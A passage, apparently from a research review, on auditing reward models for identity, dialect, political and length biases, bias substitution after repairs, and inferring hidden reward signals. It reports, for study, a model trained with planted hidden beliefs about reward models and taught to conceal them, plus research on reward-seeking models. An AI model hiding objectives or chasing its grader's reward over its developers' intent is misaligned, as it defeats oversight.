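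To test whether preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models on a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the difference was largest early in training, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then persisted. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, and needed roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference.

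That number doesn't apply to every base model. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, leaned towards communion even more than the one built on Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

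These training runs matter even to an auditor with no view on whether freedom is better than love. Both reward models were trained on the same labels, so the labels can't explain the difference between them, and an audit of the dataset alone would miss it. At most one of the models can represent the annotators correctly on this point.

### Identity statements in front of an answer

A different test seems to point to the opposite source. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer and checked which version a reward model scored higher. An unbiased model would score each version higher half the time. They trained the reward models themselves, using seven base models and several public datasets.

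One of these models, built on Llama 2 and trained on data from Reddit's legal advice forum, chose the "woman" version over the "man" version 90% of the time, and over the version with no statement 99% of the time. It chose "I am black." over "I am white." 79% of the time.

The second test measures the size of the preference, which these rates don't. It adds statements to a better and a worse answer and checks whether the reward model still picks the better one. Putting "I am a woman." in front of only the worse answer cut accuracy from 79% to 61%. Across all the gender combinations, however, accuracy changed by only about five points on average. The reward model nearly always preferred one statement over the others, but this usually affected its choice less than the quality of the answer did.

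The direction of the preference depended on the dataset. Reward models trained on Reddit data favoured women over men, and tended to favour "black" over the other racial statements and any statement over none. Those trained on HH-RLHF preferred no statement to either gender statement, and tended to rank "black" last among the racial statements. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a personal statement looks out of place in HH-RLHF, where machines wrote the answers.

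The base models started with different preferences. For example, Flan-T5 favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon favoured "hispanic" over "white". Their preferences converged after training on the Reddit data, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes largely from the preference data.

Both studies could be right. People on Reddit often describe themselves, so the votes may carry a consistent signal about such statements that overrides the base model's leaning. Few preference pairs bear on whether freedom is better than love, so the base model's leaning could remain on that question. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

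An assistant would rarely begin an answer with "I am a woman", so the test mainly shows how sensitive a reward model is to identity. Putting the statement in the user's message would be more realistic.

### Scoring answers to an opinion survey

In *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), the auditor's material is a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The reward model receives a question, its list of choices and one choice as the answer, and this repeats until every choice has a score. The scores then become a distribution of opinion:

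P(choice) = e^(score of that choice) / sum of e^(score) over all choices

Suppose four choices run from "very good" to "very bad" and score 2, 1, 0 and −1. The formula converts these scores to 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Suppose also that a group of survey respondents answered 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. To turn one distribution into the other, answers would have to move an average of 0.49 steps along the scale, out of a possible three. The match is therefore 1 − 0.49/3, or 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

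A reward model that gave all four choices the same score would get 0.83, so that result is weaker evidence of close agreement than it sounds. An auditor should include this "no opinion" baseline. The match also depends on the spread of the scores, since doubling them all would sharpen the distribution without changing the order of the choices.

Elle tested seven reward models and found that their level of agreement with different groups of people depended mostly on the model. The order of the groups was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. Agreement was highest with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

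The order may partly reflect how varied each group's answers are. A reward model with fairly even scores will match a divided group better than a united one, even if it has learned nothing about either group's opinions. The models are also old, since most of the results date from 2024.

Elle then tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by adding one of three kinds of text: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group as its answer. The effect sizes were all small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064 respectively), and most models matched the target group better without the added text.

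The formula suggests a cause, though the study doesn't isolate one. The description appears alongside every choice, and if it raises all the scores equally, the distribution doesn't change. The description helps only if the reward model has learned which opinions go with which description, and ordinary preference data does little to teach that.

Political tests also need to control for who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six language models gave left-leaning answers by default but moved to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. The rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one. There is less direct evidence about reward models, but an auditor should still run political questions with several kinds of asker, including one who reveals nothing.

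### Tests with African American Language

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rule-based software to translate 1,843 RewardBench items into AAL, then compared how 17 reward models scored the translations and the mainstream English originals. They also compared scores on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. The table gives the range across the 17 models. A positive d means that mainstream English scored higher.

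| Test | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model still pick the better answer in AAL? | machine-translated | accuracy 1 to 7 points lower |
| Which version of the same text scores higher? | machine-translated | d from 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Which version of the same text scores higher? | written by people | d from −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Which reply scores higher after an AAL prompt? | machine-translated | d from 0.34 to 0.85 |
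| Which reply scores higher after a mainstream prompt? | machine-translated | d from 0.39 to 0.96 |

Accuracy fell by four points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model chose the refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but chose the answer that gave a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

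It is less clear whether reward models penalise the dialect itself. All of them penalised it in the machine-translated texts, but on the human-written ones nine favoured AAL, six favoured mainstream English and two showed no significant difference. The translation software respells words to reflect pronunciation, and reviewers rated the respelled texts only about three out of five for naturalness. One translated answer contains "uploat" for "upload". Spelling errors alone can lower a reward model's score, so an auditor should add a control with the same number of misspellings in the mainstream text. The human-written pairs are more natural, but they are mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

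*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also finds no uniform penalty for AAL. It reports that reward models score words found only in AAL higher than words found only in standard American English when the words stand alone. In full reasoning problems, they often score AAL lower, depending on the task and the model.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models showed more bias against tweets in African American Language (AAL) when they compared two tweets directly than when they rated each one separately. An auditor should therefore test a model judge in the format the developer uses in training.

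All 17 reward models in Mire and colleagues' study scored the mainstream English reply to an African American Language (AAL) prompt higher than the AAL reply. Language models vary more. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), Phi-4 chose a standard continuation of an AAL text 60% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose the AAL continuation 63% of the time.

### Reward models for images

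Developers of image generators also use reward models, which score how well an image fits a prompt and how good it looks. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's apparent race or gender. Two widely used models, ImageReward and HPS, generally ranked images of White people highest, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest", so positive stereotypes about White people can't explain the result.

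The gap between the reward models' scores for images of women and men followed women's share of the workforce in each occupation. The models also scored men higher in a substantial number of jobs done mostly by women, but didn't score women higher in jobs done mostly by men.

Another of their experiments tested what happens when images are optimized for a higher score. The researchers began with an image of, for example, an Asian woman working as a doctor, and gave the generator only the prompt "A photo of a doctor". They then gradually adjusted the random noise from which the generator builds its image to raise the score. Optimizing for a pure measure of quality would not change the person's identity, but among images that began with a non-White subject, 76% ended with a White one under ImageReward and 89% under HPS. Images of White people overwhelmingly stayed White.

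When the researchers lowered the score instead, more of the non-White subjects kept their apparent race, which suggests that the drift comes from the score, not just from repeated editing. A classifier assigned the racial labels, so the exact percentages depend on its accuracy.

Raising the score from a third reward model, PickScore, increased the share of images flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for female subjects and seven for male subjects.

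### Choosing a standard

Before calling any of these gaps a fault, an auditor has to decide what the reward model should have done. The three main standards are equal treatment of the same content, agreement with the preferences of some population, and agreement with the developer's stated principles. The same result, such as the higher score for a mainstream English reply to a prompt in AAL, can be a fault under one standard and acceptable under another.

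Under equal treatment, the result is a fault because the two replies have the same content and should get the same score. This standard is the easiest to apply because it needs no survey, but it assumes that dialect isn't part of what makes a reply good. It also doesn't apply to "freedom" and "love", which differ in content.

A population standard would compare the gap with people's own preferences. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL below one that used standard English, including on trustworthiness and suitability for its role. If AAL speakers felt the same about these replies, the reward model would be predicting their preference correctly. The auditor would need AAL speakers to judge the same pairs, and would have to decide whether their views or those of all users should count. The original annotators are a poor substitute because some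 groups are often under-represented among them, as Li, Fang and colleagues point out in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*.

When an auditor judges a reward model against the developer's stated principles, the result depends on how those principles are worded. A reward model that favours formal language works against a promise that the assistant will adapt to the user's way of speaking, but it does what the developer intended if the promise was a consistent formal tone. A general promise to respect all users is too vague to test the scores against.

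A biased reward model can also meet the population standard if people share its bias. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank images of faces. People tended to rank real photographs higher when they found the faces more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. In four of five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. These models reflect a real human preference, but they fail as measures of image quality because the subject's attractiveness doesn't affect the quality of a photograph.

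Politics creates a similar conflict. Someone who wants a reward model to match the electorate's views would object to a left lean, but *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that aligning a model with human values makes such a lean unavoidable. If so, a reward model could follow its developer's principles and still fail a test of political balance.

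The loss of accuracy in AAL is a fault under any of the three standards. The model treats the same content differently, AAL speakers are unlikely to want worse answers, and no developer is likely to promise lower accuracy for some of its users. The finding depends on the better answer still being better after translation, which AAL speakers could check by relabelling a sample. For the more disputed gaps, the auditor should name the standard before running the test, because an auditor who chose among the three afterwards could make almost any gap pass or fail.

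## How a reward model's bias reaches the trained model, and what repairs achieve

An auditor who finds a bias in a reward model doesn't know how much that bias will change a chatbot trained on its scores. Even a bias that explains little of the variation in scores can have a large effect, because training repeatedly reinforces whatever scores highest. This also makes biases hard to repair, since training can reinforce another bias once developers have removed the first.

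### How selection amplifies a small bias

Suppose a reward model scores answers by this formula:

reward = quality + 0.3 × length

Quality and length are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the reward is 1 + 0.3², or 1.09, and length contributes 0.09 of it, about 8%. The correlation between reward and length is 0.3/√1.09, or 0.29.

Suppose the chatbot writes 16 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the best, a method called best-of-N selection. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The selected answer is therefore about half a standard deviation longer than average (0.29 × 1.77). Its quality is 1.69 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 if length had no effect. Someone who checked only whether the answers had improved would probably miss the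 length bias.

The effect is larger when the answers differ less in quality. With half the spread in quality, the selected answer would be 0.9 standard deviations longer than average. If all 16 were equally good, the longest would always be selected, whether the weight on length was 0.3 or 0.003. A chatbot can usually write a longer answer more easily than a better one, which may be why nearly all the reward gained in one of Singhal and colleagues' training runs came from length.

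Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, with a strength called β. At the ideal end point of such training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(reward/β)

In the example, the average answer becomes 0.3/β standard deviations longer, which is a full standard deviation when β is 0.3.

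Real training runs show the same pattern. In *BiasReducer*, training a small Qwen chatbot against the reward model RM-Mistral-7B lengthened its average answer from 274 words to 331, while a judge model's rating of the answers' quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

### What a fixed set of answers can miss

An audit usually scores a fixed set of answers, but training moves the chatbot towards answers that the set may not contain. Suppose the starting chatbot gives a strange kind of answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it three points above everything else. With β at 0.3, the formula multiplies that answer's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000, so it becomes 69% of all answers. An auditor who sampled 500 answers from the starting chatbot would have a 5% chance of seeing one. A training run that sampled 150,000 would produce about 15, even if the chatbot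 didn't change during training. Real training often stops well short of the result the formula predicts, but it samples far more answers than most audits do.

Labels can also mislead an auditor. Shinoda and colleagues had INF-ORM, the large reward model from their RewardBench comparison, pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The longer answer won only 50.75% of the time, so the labels showed almost no preference for length. They then trained Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on the labelled pairs using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reinforcement learning. On a standard test, Llama 3's answers became 12% longer and Gemma 2's 27% longer. An auditor who relied on the win rate would have predicted no change. Some of the growth probably comes from the training method, which often lengthens answers, and the win rate doesn't measure how much longer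 the winning answers were.

### How one bias replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens after a developer repairs a single bias. They first approximate the reward on a set of audit answers as a weighted sum of features, such as length and confidence. A feature's weight is the reward model's reliance on it. A feature is spurious if it gives no further information about true quality once the prompt and the other features are known. The standard repair subtracts the feature times its weight from the reward, which is 0.3 × length in the earlier example.

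On the audit answers, the repair always reduces the reliance on length to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so it is guaranteed to pass a retest on those answers. Its effect on training depends instead on how length correlates with other features in the answers that the starting chatbot writes.

A version of the paper's mathematical example shows why. The reward is length + confidence + quality, but only quality matters, and the repair removes length. The three features are unrelated in the audit answers. The table shows four starting chatbots that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features, with β set to 1. It gives the changes, in standard deviations, from training on the repaired reward instead of the original.

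| Outcome | Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the bias substitution case, longer answers tend to sound less confident. Training on the original reward made answers longer, which limited how confident they sounded. After the length term is removed from the reward, training makes the chatbot sound more confident. Quality also falls, because longer answers were slightly better.

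The last two classes in the scheme are "silent non-op", where neither quality nor any other spurious feature changes, and "audit-distribution sensitivity", where the same repair method has different outcomes depending on which audit answers the developer used to fit it.

The paper's main theorem is that no score calculated only from the audit answers can distinguish the four outcomes in the table, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The audit answers, original scores and repaired scores are identical in all four cases, so any benchmark built from them gives the same result in each case, even with more tests of the same kind.

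This proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also relies on audit answers that differ from those the starting chatbot would give. An auditor who samples from that chatbot and knows β can estimate the outcome by weighting each answer by e^(reward/β), as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. That estimate fails when training favours answers that the chatbot rarely wrote before, as in the one-in-10,000 example.

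A second theorem shows that comparing the chatbots trained on the original and repaired rewards is enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, because the differences between those chatbots define the outcome classes. Measuring true quality and deciding which features to track are harder. The label "bias substitution" can also mislead, because the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. In the paper's version of the example, length and confidence are positively correlated, and confidence falls.

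### The length penalty experiment

To test the idea in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama 3.2 chatbot against the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of an answer and ran each version four times. Under the strongest penalty, an answer 50 tokens shorter gains four points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 98%.

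The average answer was 204 tokens long with no penalty and 170 with the strongest penalty. The chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether its answers were right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so an evaluation that used only MMLU would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the changes.

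It is less clear that substitution caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell a lot, and pressure to be brief could reduce accuracy directly. Further runs that penalised both length and unjustified confidence would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also used only one reward model and one chatbot.

The researchers also found that sycophantic answers tend to be shorter. They studied 14,375 answers from eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controls for the chatbot and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, but in the training experiment sycophancy didn't change significantly. A correlation like this is a reason to test a feature, but it doesn't predict how training will change it.

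Few people who develop repairs have run such tests. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to show that its repair succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting the reviewers' own retests. Twelve others reported better answers after training or selection, but didn't track enough other features to rule out that a new bias had replaced the old one.

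### Calibrating scores for length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores without retraining the reward model. They fit a smooth curve of score against length for a large batch of answers, then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length. The corrected score is how far an answer scored above or below others of similar length. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor.

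Across 33 reward models, this repair raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points, with results ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2. A fixed penalty of 0.001 reward points per character raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points.

The method assumes that quality doesn't depend on length, and it can create a bias when that is false. The earlier reward model ignores length but gives long answers a higher average score (3.6 points against 2.8) because more of them are correct. Calibration cuts a correct answer's score from 4 points to 0.4 if it is long and to 1.2 if it is short, so the reward model now predicts a 69% preference for a short correct answer over a long correct one.

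Lamparth and colleagues retested the calibration on five reward models with best-of-N selection. Across all prompts in the AlpacaEval benchmark, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within individual prompts the four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original one. On school maths problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers, and maths accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Lamparth and colleagues also retested the earlier fix by Fein and colleagues, which kept its gains on four of the five.

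### Intervening on neurons

Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons in a reward model that track five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They correlate every neuron's activation with each feature on 500 RewardBench examples. When the reward model scores a new answer, they hold the most strongly correlated neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values.

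They also trained two chatbots on labels from each of two reward models, with and without each repair. The table shows the average change across the four pairings of chatbot and reward model. GPT-4 Turbo judged the chatbots' answers against its own, and the length-controlled win rate estimates how often it would prefer the chatbot's answer if both were equally long.

| Repair | Answer length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
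|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty | −22% | −5.3 points | +5.4 points |
| Length calibration | −13% | −2.9 points | +3.5 points |
| Neuron intervention | −1% | +1.4 points | +2.2 points |

The length repairs shortened answers and lowered their ordinary win rate, but the judge may itself favour long answers, so the drop isn't clear evidence of worse quality. The neuron intervention avoided most of the drop but removed little of the bias. With the reward model FsfairX, the longer answer won 63.2% of labelled pairs before the intervention and 63.4% after it, so something other than reduced length bias, possibly chance, must explain the better win rates in that case.

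The same experiments contain a possible case of substitution. With the reward model GRM, the length penalty reduced how often the answer with more exclamation marks won, from 68% of pairs to 59%. Yet the Gemma chatbot trained on those labels used more exclamation marks, 0.66 per answer compared with 0.50. The test had only 80 questions and the pattern didn't appear with FsfairX, so the test needs repeating.

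### Choosing corrections for each dataset

*BiasReducer* edits only the reward model's final layer, which turns internal activations into a score. It learns a separate correction for each of several features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, it ranks the corrections without using preference labels, based on how strongly the scores vary with the feature and how much the correction would change those scores.

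Combining several corrections raised average accuracy across five reward models from 53% to 61% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 33% to 51% on Chatbot Arena votes where style and preference conflict, and from 67% to 74% on JudgeBiasBench. An overcorrected reward model could also do well on the first two tests.

The training results are better evidence. The Qwen chatbot whose responses had grown to 331 words wrote 285 when trained on the corrected scores, and its quality rating rose to 4.53. A Llama chatbot's quality rating stayed at about 4.0, while its sycophancy score fell from 0.11 to 0.03. But the researchers ran this test with only one of their five reward models, the one that the corrections had improved most on the benchmarks. They also didn't report the trained chatbots' factual accuracy or confidence, which the length penalty had made worse.

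The single correction that worked best on the original data gained only one point on JudgeBiasBench, while one chosen for that benchmark gained six. An auditor shouldn't assume that a repair will work as well on different prompts.

### Balancing the training data

A developer can also select preference data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. This removes the need to correct for length at scoring time, but it can overcorrect.

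Suppose in 100 pairs, the longer answer is more complete in 40, the shorter one in 20, and they are equally complete in 40. Annotators who ignore length pick the more complete answer and split the equal pairs evenly, so the longer answer wins 60 times. To balance the data, the developer deletes a third of those 60 pairs at random. Longer and shorter answers now win 40 times each, but among the equally complete pairs the shorter answer wins 60% of the time. A reward model trained on this data would learn to score the shorter of two equally complete answers about 0.4 points higher.

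Published results are consistent with this kind of overcorrection. Fein and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues both see it in the newer reward models' bias against long answers. Lamparth and colleagues also see it in earlier length-balancing experiments, but those experiments didn't track other features, so substitution is also possible. There is less evidence on balancing than on the other repairs.

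### How to re-audit a repaired reward model

A re-audit should treat the repaired reward model as a new version and examine both the scores and what training does with them.

1. Retest the repaired bias. The auditor uses new prompts and matched pairs, including cases where the longer answer is better and cases where the shorter one is. The auditor also records the spread of the scores before and after the repair, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β, yet leaves benchmark accuracy unchanged.

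2. Test the features that go with it. Before seeing any results, the auditor lists the biases that might replace the repaired one. For a length repair, the list should include confidence, hedging, sycophancy and formatting, and an automated search can add others. The auditor then measures how these features correlate with length in the starting chatbot's own answers.

3. Test the trained model. The auditor trains one chatbot on the original reward and one on the repaired reward, keeping everything else the same. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two starting chatbots from different model families. Several runs of each are also needed to separate the repair's effect from ordinary variation. The quality measure must not share the reward model's biases, so factual questions with known answers are a good choice. Best-of-N selection is a cheaper substitute, but it can only pick from answers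 that the starting chatbot already writes.

4. Vary the strength of the repair if quality falls. If half the correction improves quality and the full correction reduces it, the repair was too strong. If every strength makes quality worse, the repair is probably removing something useful.

Detecting a change of 0.1 standard deviations in one feature with 80% power takes about 1,570 independent answers from each chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues do not correct for testing many features, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution. An auditor should therefore confirm any flagged feature in new training runs. A clean result covers only the features tested, so the report should name them.

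## What outsiders can infer about a reward signal they cannot see

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots publish very little about the reward signals they train with, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence. They can extrapolate from public reward models, compare a trained model with the one it started from, or study training errors that developers have disclosed. This evidence can often show that a model has a bias, but it rarely shows that the reward signal caused it.

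### How far findings on public reward models carry over

Public and private reward models probably share many biases, because many of the causes are the same. Developers get preference data from paid annotators, users' votes or other models' judgments, and an annotator who tends to pick the longer or more confident answer will do so for any developer. Most developers also use the Bradley–Terry formula, which does not account for the reasons behind a choice.

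Christian and colleagues found that two reward models trained on the same labels can still differ because each keeps some of its base model's leanings. A private reward model has presumably inherited some leanings from its base model too, but outsiders can't tell which ones from public results.

Specific false details raise scores in a public reward model from Skywork, and they resemble the minor inaccuracies that Sodhi and colleagues' rubrics tolerated for one of OpenAI's private reward models. This one match is suggestive, but their rubrics for another OpenAI reward model penalised invented details, so a finding about one private reward model may not apply even to another from the same company.

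Public reward models often disagree, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from them to private ones. FsfairX penalises emojis while Skywork-Critic favours them, and an older reward model favoured long answers while four newer ones favoured short ones. In a private system, the reward model may also be only one of several graders, the developer may have far more preference data than any public project, and its staff may have already corrected the best-known biases.

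A biased reward signal may also have little effect on the finished model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but no reinforcement learning. On tests of alignment dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating at a coding task, these versions behaved much like the production models. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. An earlier reward signal could also have shaped the example answers, if a model trained with that signal wrote or selected them.

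Public findings therefore help auditors choose what to test in a private reward model, but they predict the results poorly. Scoring the same matched pairs with a public and a private reward model would directly measure how well the findings transfer. This would take little computing, but the private model's developer would have to supply its scores.

### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives developers a point for each kind of information they disclose. In CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the reasoning model o3, OpenAI earned one of the 20 points for training data, by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It earned no points for information about its sources of human-generated data, its instructions to the people who produced that data,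 the purpose of its synthetic data, or its training stages and their learning objectives. It also did not earn the point for naming an independent organisation with direct access to the data.

Even a full score might reveal little about a reward signal. The index's model answer for the learning objectives indicator covers RLHF in one sentence, which a developer could write about almost any reward model: "RLHF aligns model outputs with human preference judgments."

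Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data among the material used after pretraining, alongside example answers and data on using tools. It also mentions new reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, problem-solving and proving theorems. An outsider can infer that human preferences played some part in training, but not how much they contributed to the total reward.

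Developers have been more willing to share the trained models. According to Stanford CRFM, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the version it planned to release, to test for risks such as deception and cyberattacks. Those assessors could see how the model's behaviour changed between versions, and the next methods use this kind of evidence.

### Comparing a trained model with its starting point

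If an outsider has both the starting model and the trained one, it is sometimes possible to calculate which answers the training rewarded. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the ideal end point of reinforcement learning makes an answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

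Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give that answer. Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the auditor compares two answers to the same prompt:

r(A) − r(B) = β [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))]

Suppose the starting model gives two short answers, A and B, a probability of 2% each, and the trained model gives A 6% and B 1%. A's probability has tripled and B's has halved, so the reward gap is β × (ln 3 + ln 2), or about 1.79β. If β is 1, the gap is 1.79 points, which in a Bradley–Terry reward model means a predicted 86% preference for A. If β is 0.1, the gap is 0.18 points and the predicted preference is 54%. An auditor who doesn't know β can therefore learn which answer received the higher reward and how one gap compares with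 another, but not how large any gap is.

For longer answers, the auditor adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. The auditor therefore needs to get probabilities from both models for text of their own choosing, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

The formula is exact only when reinforcement learning with this penalty has reached its optimum. Real runs usually stop earlier, so the result is approximate. Direct preference optimisation defines its reward with the same formula, so for a chatbot trained this way the formula gives the implied reward even if training stopped early, although that reward may predict the labels badly. The formula doesn't hold for supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward, or for reinforcement learning without the penalty. If a developer trains a chatbot to reproduce best-of-N selection, an answer's probability still rises with its reward, but the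 change depends on the answer's rank among the alternatives, not on its score.

The auditor also needs a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning began. Developers who release their models' weights may publish the base model and the finished assistant but not the version in between. Suppose a developer first uses example answers to teach a model to write at length, then applies a reward that ignores length. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant would suggest that the reward favoured long answers. In the Gemini experiment, supervised fine-tuning alone reproduced most of the behaviour the team measured, so this could be a serious problem.

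### Diff Mining

An auditor can also compare two models without having any particular answers in mind. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for words that training has made more likely, even in text unrelated to that training. The method uses logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities.

1. Both models read the same passages of ordinary web text. The suggested settings are 1,000 passages and the first 30 positions in each.
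2. At each position, the auditor subtracts the starting model's logits from the trained model's and lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
3. The auditor counts how often each token appears across all 30,000 lists and reads the most frequent ones.

At any one position, the difference in logits equals the log-probability ratio plus a constant. The method therefore measures the same kind of change as the reward formula, but for single tokens in unrelated text rather than whole answers to a prompt. Both models must use the same set of tokens.

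Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on a model from an auditing game, in which researchers try to find behaviour that others have planted. The model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and further training had taught it to hide them. The tokens that Diff Mining found were related to at least a third of the beliefs. The table shows some of them.

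| Rank | Token | Planted belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kotlin | Reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| 8 | chocolate | Reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it is inappropriate |
| 12 | decimal | Reward models prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
| 24 | math | Reward models prefer maths answers that reassure the user that maths can be difficult |
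| 31 | JavaScript | Reward models penalise semicolons in JavaScript |

These tokens are good leads, but they indicate a topic, not a preference. From "Kotlin" alone, an auditor can't tell that the belief concerns nullable types, or whether they raise or lower the score. Relevant tokens are also much easier to recognise with the list of 52 beliefs at hand. On other fine-tuned models, Kocher and colleagues gave the tokens to an AI agent that didn't know what the models had been trained on. The agent identified the subject of the training better with the tokens than without them, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the subject.

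The choice of text also affects what the method finds. On Spanish text, it found words for colours, which matched a planted belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. On school maths problems, it found another belief, about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who used only English web text could have missed both.

The main limitation for auditing reward signals is that this model had learned claims about reward models. Several of its highest-ranked tokens were variants of "AI", which is consistent with that training. A chatbot trained against a reward model that favours chocolate would not learn of the preference from a description. It would only receive higher scores for recipes with chocolate, which might leave weaker or different traces. The experiment is therefore good evidence that logits can reveal what a model has learned, but only indirect evidence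 that they can reveal a real reward signal.

### Why different rewards can produce the same behaviour

Even complete knowledge of a chatbot's behaviour wouldn't be enough to identify its reward signal. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward along with β, the weight on the KL penalty, doesn't change the model that training would ideally produce.

Other differences between reward signals can matter without affecting the chatbot's behavior. For example, a reward signal might give five extra points to any answer that contains a forged quotation. If training never sampled such an answer, the chatbot would behave exactly as it would without that flaw. The flaw could still cause harm if the developer used the same reward signal to train a later model that does write such answers.

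Features that occur together cause a similar problem. Suppose one reward signal gives a point for citing a source and another gives a point for sounding authoritative. If the authoritative answers written during training are exactly the ones that cite a source, both signals will train the same chatbot. Someone who sees only the chatbot may never learn which signal trained it, but someone who could submit answers to the signal would need only two, an authoritative one with no source and a hesitant one that cites a source. Singhal and colleagues found a version of this problem when they trained chatbots with a reward for length alone and judges liked them about as much as normally trained ones.

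### A test with checkpoints from inside OpenAI

A model might also learn to do whatever it expects its grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model will behave identically to one that follows the developer's intentions.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tell these cases apart by changing what the model has learned about its grader. They write fictional documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that describe what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. They then fine-tune two copies of the same model on opposite versions of these documents. If f is a feature of the model's output, such as a certain coding style, the measure is:

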